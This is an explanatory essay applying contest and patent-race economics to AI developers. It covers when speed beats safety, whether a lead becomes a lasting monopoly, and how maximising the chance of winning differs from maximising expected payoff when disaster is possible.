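# How AI developers choose what to deploy and disclose when only the first wins

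## What a winner-take-all race is

A winner-take-all race is a competition in which several developers pursue the same goal and the first to reach it receives the whole prize. Economists first studied such races through patents, which give the first inventor the exclusive right to sell an invention. Some now apply the same mathematics to companies that build artificial intelligence, where the prize might be a dominant market position or sole possession of a very capable system. Whether AI offers a prize of that kind is an open question. The assumption matters because it changes a developer's incentives about how fast to work, how many tests to skip, when to release a system and how much to tell outsiders.

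In a simple example, two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100 that goes to whichever finishes first. Each can work carefully or fast. A careful developer's system never causes a disaster. A fast developer skips tests, and if it wins, its system has a safety level of 0.7, meaning a 30% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. When both work at the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. A fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time.

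In the vocabulary of game theory, A and B are the players, "careful" and "fast" are their strategies, and what a player ends up with is its payoff. A player's win probability is its chance of finishing first. Its expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If A works fast against a careful B, A's win probability is 0.8, but its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56, because three wins in ten end in disaster. B's expected payoff is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The four possible combinations look like this, with A's expected payoff first:

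| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 50, 50 | 20, 56 |
| A fast | 56, 20 | 35, 35 |

A earns more by working fast, whether B works carefully (56 against 50) or fast (35 against 20), and the same holds for B. The only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, is therefore for both to work fast and earn 35 each. If both worked carefully, each would earn 50 and still have a one-half chance of winning.

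### From effort to a chance of winning

The figure of eight in ten was an assumption. A fuller model needs a contest success function, which is economists' term for a rule that turns what each developer does into a chance of winning. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, surveys the common ones. Under the crudest, the developer with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, and a coin toss settles a tie. Economists call this rule the all-pay auction because each developer's effort is like a bid that it must pay even if it loses.

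A less strict rule works like a lottery. If A puts in effort x and B puts in effort y, A wins with probability x/(x+y), so 60 units against 40 give A a 60% chance. The two rules are related, because even if the best performance always wins, performance may combine effort with luck, and someone who sees only the efforts can then at best give a probability of winning. Jia and colleagues explain that if luck multiplies effort and follows an exponential distribution, that probability is exactly x/(x+y). If luck is added to effort instead, other formulas follow, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts rather than their ratio.

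A third rule, which Loury (1979) applied to patents in *Market Structure And Innovation*, accounts for time. A firm's investment sets the rate h at which success arrives at random, so its chance of having succeeded by time t is 1 − e^(−ht). Suppose A's rate is 0.3 a year and B's is 0.2. The first success then arrives at the combined rate of 0.5 a year, or after two years on average, and the chance that A achieves it is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. As in the lottery rule, a firm's chance of winning is its share of the total, but this rule also gives the timing. The chance that A has won by the end of the second year is 0.6 × (1 − e^(−1)), or about 38%.

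Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that the output of all these formulas can be read as either a probability of winning or a share of the prize. Only the first reading describes a winner-take-all race. If the prize is worth 100, a developer with a figure of 0.6 has a 60% chance of getting 100 and a 40% chance of getting nothing under the first reading, but gets 60 for certain under the second. The average payoff is the same, so the difference doesn't matter to a developer that cares only about its average, but it does matter to a company that would go bankrupt if it got nothing.

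### Decisiveness

Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. The lottery rule can accommodate any degree of it once an exponent µ is added, so that A wins with probability x^µ/(x^µ + y^µ). As µ approaches zero, effort stops mattering and the contest becomes a pure lottery; as µ grows without limit, the formula approaches the rule that the highest score wins. Here is what the same lead, 110 units against 100, is worth along the way:

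| Decisiveness µ | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 52.4% |
| 5 | 61.7% |
| 20 | 87.1% |
| no limit | 100% |

Developers' behaviour depends on how much a little extra effort improves their chance of winning. If two developers are level, 1% more effort raises the chance of winning by about a quarter of a percentage point when µ is 1, and by about five points when µ is 20. Saving a week by cutting a safety test is therefore hardly worthwhile when µ is 1, but may decide the race when µ is 20.

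The chance of winning also depends on whether the rule compares ratios or differences. Under the ratio rule with µ at 5, a ten-unit lead gives a 61.7% chance at 110 against 100 but only 51.2% at 1,010 against 1,000. Hirshleifer's alternative is a logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(k(y−x))), which uses k in place of µ and depends only on the difference. With k at 0.04, a ten-unit lead gives 59.9% in both cases.

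Hirshleifer showed that the modeller's choice between these rules determines whether mutual restraint is possible. Under the ratio rule, two players can never both make no effort in equilibrium, because the smallest effort by one raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%. The logistic rule does allow this outcome. With k at 0.04 and a prize of 100, the first unit of effort raises the chance of winning by about one percentage point. That is worth 1 and costs 1, so neither player gains by starting, and each keeps an expected 50. If k doubles, the same unit is worth 2, and mutual inaction is no longer an equilibrium. One player may also give up alone. When the prize was worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, Hirshleifer's equilibrium had the first spending about 66 and the second spending nothing, which left the second a 7% chance of winning.

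### What a developer can choose

An AI developer decides more than how much effort to make. It chooses its speed, which includes how many people and how much computing power to commit, and how soon to train the next system. It also chooses how much to spend on safety, since testing and safeguards take time but make the finished system less likely to cause a disaster. A third choice is how much risk to take in research. A developer may choose an untried design that will either leap ahead or fail over a dependable one with the same average result. This risk is separate from safety because the design's failure need not hurt anybody else.

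Once a system works, its developer decides how to deploy it. Public deployment makes the system available to customers or the public, while internal deployment keeps it inside the company, where it may still speed up the developer by helping with further AI research. The developer separately decides what to disclose to outsiders, which may include research results, the system's capabilities, its risks, or the model itself. Developers usually disclose a model by releasing open weights, which means publishing its trained parameters so that others can run and modify it.

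Deployment and disclosure are easy to confuse, and "release" can mean either. A company that sells online access to a model but keeps its design and weights secret has deployed the model widely while disclosing little about it. A company that publishes a paper or a test score for a system that no customer can use has done the reverse. A company can also use a system privately without telling anyone. Publishing a model's weights both discloses them and deploys the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can use it.

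Public deployment brings revenue and users, while disclosure changes what rivals know, and an announcement alone can be enough to do that. Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, model a two-stage winner-takes-all race in which the firms are unsure whether the project is feasible. When one firm succeeds in the first stage, its rival falls behind but also learns that the stage can be passed. The rival then stays in the race only if the product is valuable enough. They use superconductivity as a real-world example. In 1986 Bednorz and Müller reported it in ceramics at 35 kelvin, a temperature that had seemed impossible. A year later another team presented materials that worked at around 90 kelvin, and hundreds of scientists joined the search.

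### From patent races to AI races

The economists who built the first patent-race models asked whether competition produces too much research or too little. In Loury's model, each firm pays for its research at the outset. Adding firms makes each invest less, but the invention still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. Together they overspend, because no firm accounts for how its own effort reduces the others' chances. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, reformulated Loury's model so that firms pay as they go, and found that each firm invests more when rivalry increases. Extra rivals reduce a firm's chance of winning in both models. The results differ because in the second model extra rivals also reduce what the firm expects to spend, since spending stops once anyone succeeds. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed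 of R&D*, concluded that a market may carry out research too fast and with too little risk-taking, so faster research is not necessarily riskier.

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, allowed firms to vary their research spending over time. In the model, a firm succeeds when it perfects the invention, but wins only if it does so before any rival. The others may still collect an imitator's payoff. The effect of rivalry on research effort depends largely on whether the winner takes everything. More rivals lead each firm to increase its effort when imitators get nothing, but can lead it to reduce its effort when imitation is profitable.

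In all of these models, what a firm has learned from past research has no bearing on its current effort. This comes from the random-arrival rule, and Doraszelski (2003) traces it to the exponential distribution, which has no memory. After ten years without success, a firm is in the same position as a newcomer with the same budget. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that such a contest is not really a race, because nobody can ever pull ahead.

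In their own model, the chance of discovery grows with experience, one firm starts slightly earlier, and the patent is not valuable enough to repay both firms for staying to the end. The early starter will be the first to gain enough experience that staying is profitable even against a rival. After that it will not leave, and the follower would lose money by continuing. The follower foresees this and quits at once, however small the headstart and even if its chance of winning is nearly as good as the leader's. If research has two stages, the follower may stumble on the preliminary invention first and leapfrog the leader, and that hope can keep it in the race. Harris and Vickers studied the same dynamics, and their 1987 paper, as Dosis and Muthoo summarise it, found that the leader works harder than the laggard and that effort rises as the gap closes.

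In any of these races, a loser wastes its research budget at worst. Models of AI races add the risk of a disaster that harms everyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this risk in a one-off choice between safety and speed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models it in a race that unfolds over time. The risk of disaster at each moment depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and a disaster permanently ends all firms' profits. Because the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, a firm that has stopped developing it is still at risk for as long as its rival continues.

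Suppose that in the opening example A and B each also have an existing business worth 50, which a shared disaster would destroy along with the prize. If both are careful, each now expects 100. A developer that switches to fast work against a careful rival expects 94, because its 56 from the race comes with a 24% chance of losing the business, so it no longer gains by switching. But if both are fast, each expects 70, and one that turns careful alone expects only 58. There are now two equilibria, one careful and one fast, and which one the developers reach depends on what each believes the other will do. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's race, a firm continues whatever its rival does while the risk is low relative to the profit from going further. Once the risk is high enough, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

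## Whether only the first developer wins

Every winner-take-all model assumes that whoever comes second gets nothing. Patent law makes this nearly true in a patent race. But no law gives the first developer of a powerful AI system the sole right to build one, so its rivals would end up with nothing only if the technology or the market excluded them.

The first developer may not win the whole market. Suppose a market earns 10 a year and developers discount future income at 10% a year, so that owning the whole market permanently is worth 100. Under winner-take-all, the first developer gets 100 and the second gets nothing. A rule that gives the first developer a larger share might instead split the market 70 to 30. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, assume this kind of advantage in their model of deployment and treat winner-take-all as the extreme case. A temporary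 lead is worth much less. If the first developer has the market to itself for four months and then splits it evenly with a rival, its position is worth about 52 and the rival's about 48. Under any of these rules, a disaster can destroy the prize and leave even the first developer with nothing.

An argument that only the first developer wins has to explain why a narrow lead, such as 52 to 48, would let the leader take everything. The usual argument has four premises: users' data improve the leader's models, AI speeds up the leader's own research, customers find it hard or expensive to switch, and the resulting advantage lasts long enough to keep rivals out. Without the last premise, the other three support only a larger share for the first developer.

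### Data from users

A deployed system collects users' prompts, corrections and preferences. Its developer can use this data to train a better version, which attracts more users, who then provide more data. Choi and colleagues note that such data help most with specialised tasks and unusual requests, which are hard for a developer to foresee. If good public training text runs short, private data will become even more valuable.

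However, a rival can get some of the benefit without the users. It can send the leader's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice loosely called distillation. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reviews the extent of this practice. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, and about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model.

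Copies, especially small ones, lose some ability. R1 scores 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower come close to the leaders' broad capabilities with several times less computing power, but not with ten times less. Ten times is roughly the disadvantage many Chinese and open-weight developers face.

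### AI that speeds up its developer's research

A developer with better models than its rivals can use them to build the next generation sooner. If that repeats, its lead grows. This is the most important premise in the argument for a lasting advantage, and developers have begun to publish relevant figures.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. The company made the estimate itself, from Slack messages and other internal records.

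METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of Anthropic on 5 November. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said full details risked giving others a roadmap for going faster, so he evidently thinks rivals could imitate the methods.

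Research can speed up without the process sustaining itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stood still. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

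One analysis puts the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, as Epoch AI explains, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The capability term is then about 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to add about 15% to research effort.

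For a rough comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. That works out to about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising. METR's later estimate doesn't overturn the calculation, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing while its research sped up.

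Other parts of the work may slow the process. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was producing so much code.

None of these figures compares Anthropic with its rivals. If every developer's research doubles in speed, none gains a lead. A developer that sells access to its best model lets rivals use it in their own research, and a follower could use it to build the next model without having paid for the earlier generations. The leader still has its newest models before anyone else and can afford to run more copies of them. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged this advantage perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years.

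### Customers who stay

An AI agent that has learned a customer's habits is awkward to replace. The customer loses the personalisation, has to set up the new agent, and may find that other software doesn't work with it. Choi and colleagues therefore count switching costs as another source of first-mover advantage.

Companies have nonetheless been replacing premium models with cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026). At the time, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of competing models. That ranking exaggerates how easily customers switch, because people who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Most of Claude's users probably reach it some other way.

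A better reason to doubt that only the first developer wins is that much corporate work doesn't need the most capable model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. A developer can earn money from such work without ever taking the lead.

### How long a lead lasts

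OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for nearly as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. This count includes changes between models from the same developer. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data from GPT-4 onwards, counts 12 changes between developers.

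The margins are small too. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, which ProPakistani reported as Anthropic's first lead since June 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares models by how people vote between their answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had the highest rating, 1,503, and OpenAI was fourth among companies with 1,481. Under the standard formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time.

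The lead has moved within a small group, however. Since 2023 every model at the top of the index has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Open-weight models have also stayed behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of their lag:

| Capability | Published | Lag behind the best closed models |
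|---|---|---|
| General index | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The longer lags come from narrower tests, so the table doesn't establish that open models are falling further behind. The general figures may be too low, though. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

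Followers stay this close partly because they learn from a success what is possible, as they did in the search for superconductors. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months, some trained with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But Epoch AI doubts that imitation alone can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. A follower must still find out which ideas work and then spend perhaps three months on a training run, while the leader moves on and copies the follower's ideas too.

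Open weights save a follower most of that effort. Stealing a closed model's weights would too, because the thief would get the results of the leader's research without paying for it. The thief would still need computers to run the model.

The value of a lead, even an uncontested one, depends on what the leader can do with it. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* makes this point to people who want the United States to beat China to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans across most intellectual work. If America got there a year or two early, it could try to sabotage China's programme by hacking, seek a ban on rival systems, license the technology to China, or enjoy faster growth until China caught up. The essay argues that supporters of the race rarely say which of these they expect a real government to choose. A company with a four-month lead has less drastic options, such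 as signing long contracts or buying more computing power with its early revenue. It could also use its best models for research, which might turn a short lead into a long one.

### Why a later threshold could be different

All of this turnover happened while AI contributed only modestly to AI research. If that contribution grows, a delay of the same length could put a follower much further behind. In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, this depends on how much the pace of improvement rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. If the pace rises by less than 1%, growth slows as technology advances. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth stays steady, and if it rises by more, growth accelerates.

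If two developers follow the same path four months apart, without copying each other, the leader's advantage depends on the response. If the response is exactly 1% and efficiency triples every year, the leader's algorithms are always 1.44 times as efficient as the follower's. If it is 0.5%, the leader's advantage shrinks from 2.25 times after one year to 1.19 times after four. If it is 2%, growth accelerates until the formula gives infinite efficiency on a particular date. The leader's algorithms are 1.17 times as efficient as the follower's two years before the leader reaches that date, and five times as efficient one month before. A shortage of computing power or data would stop this acceleration before then, but the gap might already be very large.

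Imitation could also become harder, because rivals can train on a leader's outputs only while outsiders can use its models. Epoch AI points out that leading developers could keep their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers. They would have more reason to do so if using a model for research became worth more than selling it. Seven weeks at the top is therefore good evidence about a market in which developers sell their best systems, but much weaker evidence if they restrict access to them.

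AI development may never reach that threshold, or may not stay past it. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves some algorithms until the ones it can't improve limit further progress. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was. METR found no evidence of a major obstacle to Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

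### What second place is worth

The opening example shows how much depends on this. Suppose its odds and its risk of disaster stay the same, but the loser keeps part of the 100 and a disaster destroys only the winner's part. A's expected payoffs become:

| Loser's share | Both careful | A fast, B careful | A careful, B fast | Both fast | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 56 | 20 | 35 | both fast |
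| 20 | 50 | 48.8 | 32 | 38 | both careful, or both fast |
| 40 | 50 | 41.6 | 44 | 41 | both careful |

Working fast is the better choice, whatever the rival does, only if second place is worth less than about 17. If second place is worth more than about 33, careful work is always better. That upper figure rises to about 42 if the disaster also destroys the loser's share, because a careful developer that loses to a fast one might then lose its share too.

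The payoff of coming second therefore varies, and a conclusion that holds when it is zero may fail when it is 20. Imitation and open weights raise it, as would an agreement to share the prize. Developers may also disagree about how large it is. One that expects today's market to continue could put it near 48, while one that expects a threshold could put it near zero, and the two would then behave differently in the same race.

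## Maximising the chance of winning and maximising expected payoff

Developers that agree on what second place is worth may still choose differently, because their goals may differ. A payoff-maximiser, like both developers in the opening example, weighs the prize against the chance of a disaster and the value of coming second. A win-maximiser picks whatever gives it the highest chance of finishing first.

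### When the two aims agree

Suppose winning pays V, losing pays L, and every available action costs the same. An action that gives a developer a win probability of p then has an expected payoff, before that common cost, of

pV + (1 − p)L = L + p(V − L)

Suppose a developer receives a fixed payoff V if it wins and L if it loses, and its chance of winning is p. Its expected payoff is pV + (1 − p)L. Since V is larger than L, the expected payoff rises with p, so ranking actions by expected payoff gives the same order as ranking them by chance of winning. If V is 100 and L is 20, a 60% chance of winning gives an expected payoff of 68, and a 50% chance gives 60. If L were −500, the expected payoffs would be −140 and −200, and the 60% chance would still rank higher.

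Attitude to risk makes no difference either. A cautious developer may value a payoff of 100 at much less than twice a payoff of 50, but with only two possible outcomes, it never has to choose between a sure 50 and a gamble on 100. Its choices only change the probability of getting V.

The two aims can stay close even when costs differ, if the prize is large enough. *Risk-bearing in a winner-take-all contest* (Rtischev, 2008) models two players with unequal wealth who may stake some of it in a lottery. Whoever is richer afterwards receives a prize. A player who cares only about wealth never enters a lottery that loses money on average. Once the prize is worth more than any wealth the players could reach, each chooses the bet with the best chance of winning it, and takes the cheapest if several bets offer the same chance.

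This result depends on how bets affect the odds. In Rtischev's model the chance of winning takes only a few values, so a larger bet either raises it to the next value or leaves it unchanged. Under the lottery rule, where the chance of winning is x/(x+y), each extra unit of effort adds a little less than the one before. If a rival puts in 100 units, each unit costs 1, and the prize is 10,000, a payoff-maximiser does best with 900 units and a 90% chance. A win-maximiser would buy another 1,000 units to raise that chance to 95%, even though they cost 1,000 and add only 500 to the expected prize.

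### Where they part

*Strategic Betting for Competitive Agents* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) is about computer programs that compete in trading and poker tournaments, where the program with the most money at the end wins. In the paper's example, one program is certain to finish with $50. Its opponent can take a certain $40 or a gamble that pays $60 half the time and $10 the other half. The gamble pays $35 on average, so a program that maximises its expected payoff takes the $40 and is sure to lose. A program that maximises its chance of winning takes the gamble and wins half the time.

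Wagman and Conitzer add that this is no objection to maximising expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice. Someone who values a win at 1 and a loss at 0 still maximises an expected payoff, measured in wins instead of dollars. The two aims therefore differ in what a developer counts as a payoff, and a modeller who assumes that only winning counts has also assumed that costs, disasters and coming second don't matter.

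Costs are the simplest reason the two goals lead to different choices. In another version of the game, each of two players first buys a budget and then gambles with it for the prize. If the prize is 100, each spends 50 in equilibrium and has an even chance of winning, so neither expects to gain anything. A payoff-maximiser would drop out if its rival spent more than 50, whereas a win-maximiser would keep spending as long as it had money.

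When rushing can destroy the prize, the two aims can lead to different choices even if costs are equal. Suppose a developer using option A wins 60% of the time, and its system is safe in 90% of those wins. Option B is faster and wins 75% of the time, but the system is safe in only 60% of those wins. A developer maximising its chance of winning picks B. If the prize is worth 100 and the developer gets nothing from losing or from a disaster, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.9 × 100 = 54 for A and 0.75 × 0.6 × 100 = 45 for B, so a developer maximising expected payoff picks A.

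A payoff for second place matters here because disaster is a third outcome, worse than losing. Without that outcome, the payoff wouldn't separate the two aims, because L in the equation can be any number below V. If losing to a safe rival is worth 40 and the rival is always safe, A is worth 54 + 0.4 × 40 = 70 and B is worth 45 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. A's advantage grows from 9 to 15 because A comes second more often. If the rival is safe only half the time, second place is worth 20 on average, so A is worth 62 and B is worth 50.

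The prize may also depend on how a developer wins it. A developer could raise its chance of winning from 60% to 75% by promising half its future revenue to a cloud company in exchange for computing power. With a prize of 100 and no risk of disaster, its expected payoff would fall from 60 to 37.5. The payoff from losing can vary too. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) compares what a developer would earn by winning the second of two periods with what it could earn by "harvesting", which means taking the highest profit available in the first period when it is going to lose the second. Winning is not guaranteed to be more profitable.

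### Whether a disastrous win counts

The win-maximiser chose B because all of B's wins counted, including the 40% that end in disaster. If only safe wins count, A wins 54% of the time and B 45%, so the win-maximiser also chooses A. Defining a win as a safe win can therefore remove much of the apparent conflict between the two aims.

A developer that counts only safe wins still regards a disaster and a safe second place as equally bad, so its choice can differ from the one that maximises expected payoff. If B won 95% of the time instead of 75%, it would win safely 57% of the time, more than A's 54%. But with second place worth 40, B's expected payoff would be 59, well below A's 70.

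Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give a formula that keeps all of these outcomes apart. They model two countries that are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically relevant work. A country's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the country's safety level and r is its rival's. A safe win is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the loser gets nothing. C is the loss each country suffers in a disaster, whichever of them causes it, and can be greater than 1.

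If W is 1 and C is 0, the formula reduces to s × P(win), the chance of a safe win. If C, the cost of disaster, is above zero, a disaster is worse than a safe defeat. When W and C are both 1 and the rival is safe, A's expected payoff in the example is 0.48 and B's is 0.15.

### Maximising the margin

A developer may also care about how far ahead it finishes. A margin-maximiser maximises the expected difference between its own payoff and its best rival's. In Wagman and Conitzer's example, it makes the same choice as a developer maximising earnings, because the rival has $50 whatever happens. The sure $40 leaves a deficit of $10, while the gamble leaves an average deficit of $15.

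The answer changes when a developer's choice also affects what its rival gets. Suppose A and B stay as they were, with a single rival that is always safe. Winning is worth 100, second place is worth 40, and a disaster leaves both developers with nothing. A new option, C, is faster than both A and B and wins 80% of the time, but it is safe in only 40% of its wins.

| Option | Chance of winning | Expected payoff | Expected margin |
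|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | **70** | 8.4 |
| B | 75% | 55 | **12** |
| C | **80%** | 40 | 7.2 |

The three aims now lead to three different choices. A safe win puts the developer 60 ahead, a loss puts it 60 behind, and a disaster leaves it level with its rival. The margin-maximiser therefore treats a disaster as a draw. It prefers B to A because B turns many losses into draws, but it rejects C because C also turns too many wins into draws.

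Political scientists have met the same problem with candidates, who might maximise their votes, their lead over the opponent or their chance of victory. Patty's *Equivalence of Objectives in Two Candidate Elections* (2002) gives sufficient conditions for all three goals to lead to the same strategy. It also gives counterexamples to two often-cited claims that they do so in large elections.

A shared disaster can also have no effect on a payoff-maximiser's decision. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), each of two players compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. Suppose the prize is 100, a system is safe 70% of the time, a disaster lowers each player's payoff by 300, deploying lowers the deployer's payoff by 10, and the loser gets nothing. The player that deploys first expects 70 − 90 − 10 = −30, while the one that waits expects −90. Deploying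 first is better by 60, and would still be better by 60 if a disaster lowered each payoff by 3,000. With the other figures unchanged, a player deploys if the prize exceeds about 14, although it expects a loss until the prize reaches about 143.

Tan concludes that making the disaster worse won't deter anyone from deploying. That follows only if the rival will deploy anyway, and just as unsafely. If the rival would also wait, the choice is between payoffs of −30 and 0, and a large enough disaster does deter deployment. Waiting would also improve safety, which increases with research time in the model.

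### Why two win-maximisers have nothing to trade

If one of two developers must win a race, their win probabilities add up to one. Whatever raises one developer's chance lowers the other's by the same amount, so no agreement can raise both.

In the opening example, payoff-maximisers would each gain 15 if both moved from fast to careful work. Win-maximisers would gain nothing, because each has an even chance of winning either way, and one that slowed down alone would lower its chance by 30 percentage points. Neither could pay the other to slow down, with money or a share of the prize, because a pure win-maximiser values only winning.

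Two such developers wouldn't necessarily resist a slowdown that someone else imposed. If it left their odds of winning exactly the same, they would be indifferent to it, and even a slight concern for cost or survival would make them welcome it. But if a pause cut the leader's chance of winning from 60% to 59%, no other benefit could compensate the leader for the lost percentage point.

In the repeated game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), safe development moves a player forward one step a round and unsafe development one and a half. Two players who always make the same choice therefore tie and split the final prize, whether they choose safe or unsafe development. But a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned, which gives payoff-maximisers a reason to prefer the safe tie.

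Developers can again both gain from an agreement when it is possible for neither to win. Wagman and Conitzer point out that their game stops being zero-sum if a player has to reach a minimum score to win. Counting only safe wins has the same effect. When both developers in the opening example work fast, neither has a safe win 30% of the time, so both would gain if both were careful. They would still need a way to enforce the agreement, because either could do better by breaking it.

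Two margin-maximisers are in the same position as two win-maximisers, since one's lead is the other's deficit. Scholars of international relations call this the relative gains problem. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal agrees that it impedes cooperation between two states but finds that it matters much less when there are more than two. The same is true of win-maximisers. If three developers each have a one-third chance, two of them might pool their research and raise their chances to 40% each, at the third's expense.

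For those maximising expected payoff, whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on how bad a disaster would be. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each country either pauses, which makes its system completely safe, or races with a 15% risk of disaster. A country that pauses is slower but can still win. Suppose two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and the model's uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels the paper plots. A country that races against one that pauses then wins about 82% of the time.

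Their formulas give two thresholds in this case. If the other country is pausing, pausing is best once the loss from a disaster is at least 1.6 times the gain from a safe win. If the other country is racing, pausing is best only once the loss is at least 8.9 times the gain. Between these thresholds, there are two equilibria, one in which both countries pause and one in which both race. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. A country that maximises only its chance of winning has no such thresholds, because it doesn't consider the loss from a disaster.

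*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise suggests that adding shared existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### The belief that losing is intolerable

Some people argue that losing would be so bad that winning is all that matters, though few say that they want to win whatever happens afterwards. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two examples of this argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently. The commentator Hunter Ash argued that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a side that holds back would have no way to respond if the other succeeded.

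In the example of A and B, this argument works only if losing is worse than a disaster. If a disaster is worth 0 and the rival is always safe, a payoff-maximiser switches to B only when losing is worth less than −60. If a disaster is worth −100, losing has to be worth less than −220. Someone may believe that losing to a particular rival would be worse than a catastrophe that ruins everyone, but that claim is much stronger than the claim that losing would be terrible.

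Ash's figure of 50% also needs a special assumption. A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. The opening example is one. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that a race to superintelligence stops being one when the risk is high enough. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone can't lose to its rival, so it either wins V or causes a disaster that costs it D. Building alone is unattractive if the chance of disaster is greater than

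V / (V + D)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. It reaches 50% only if the disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. A reader replied that this might well be true for someone who expects winning to bring control of the far future or a cure for ageing. The payoff from losing doesn't appear in the formula, so the fear of losing can't be what rules out a mutual pause.

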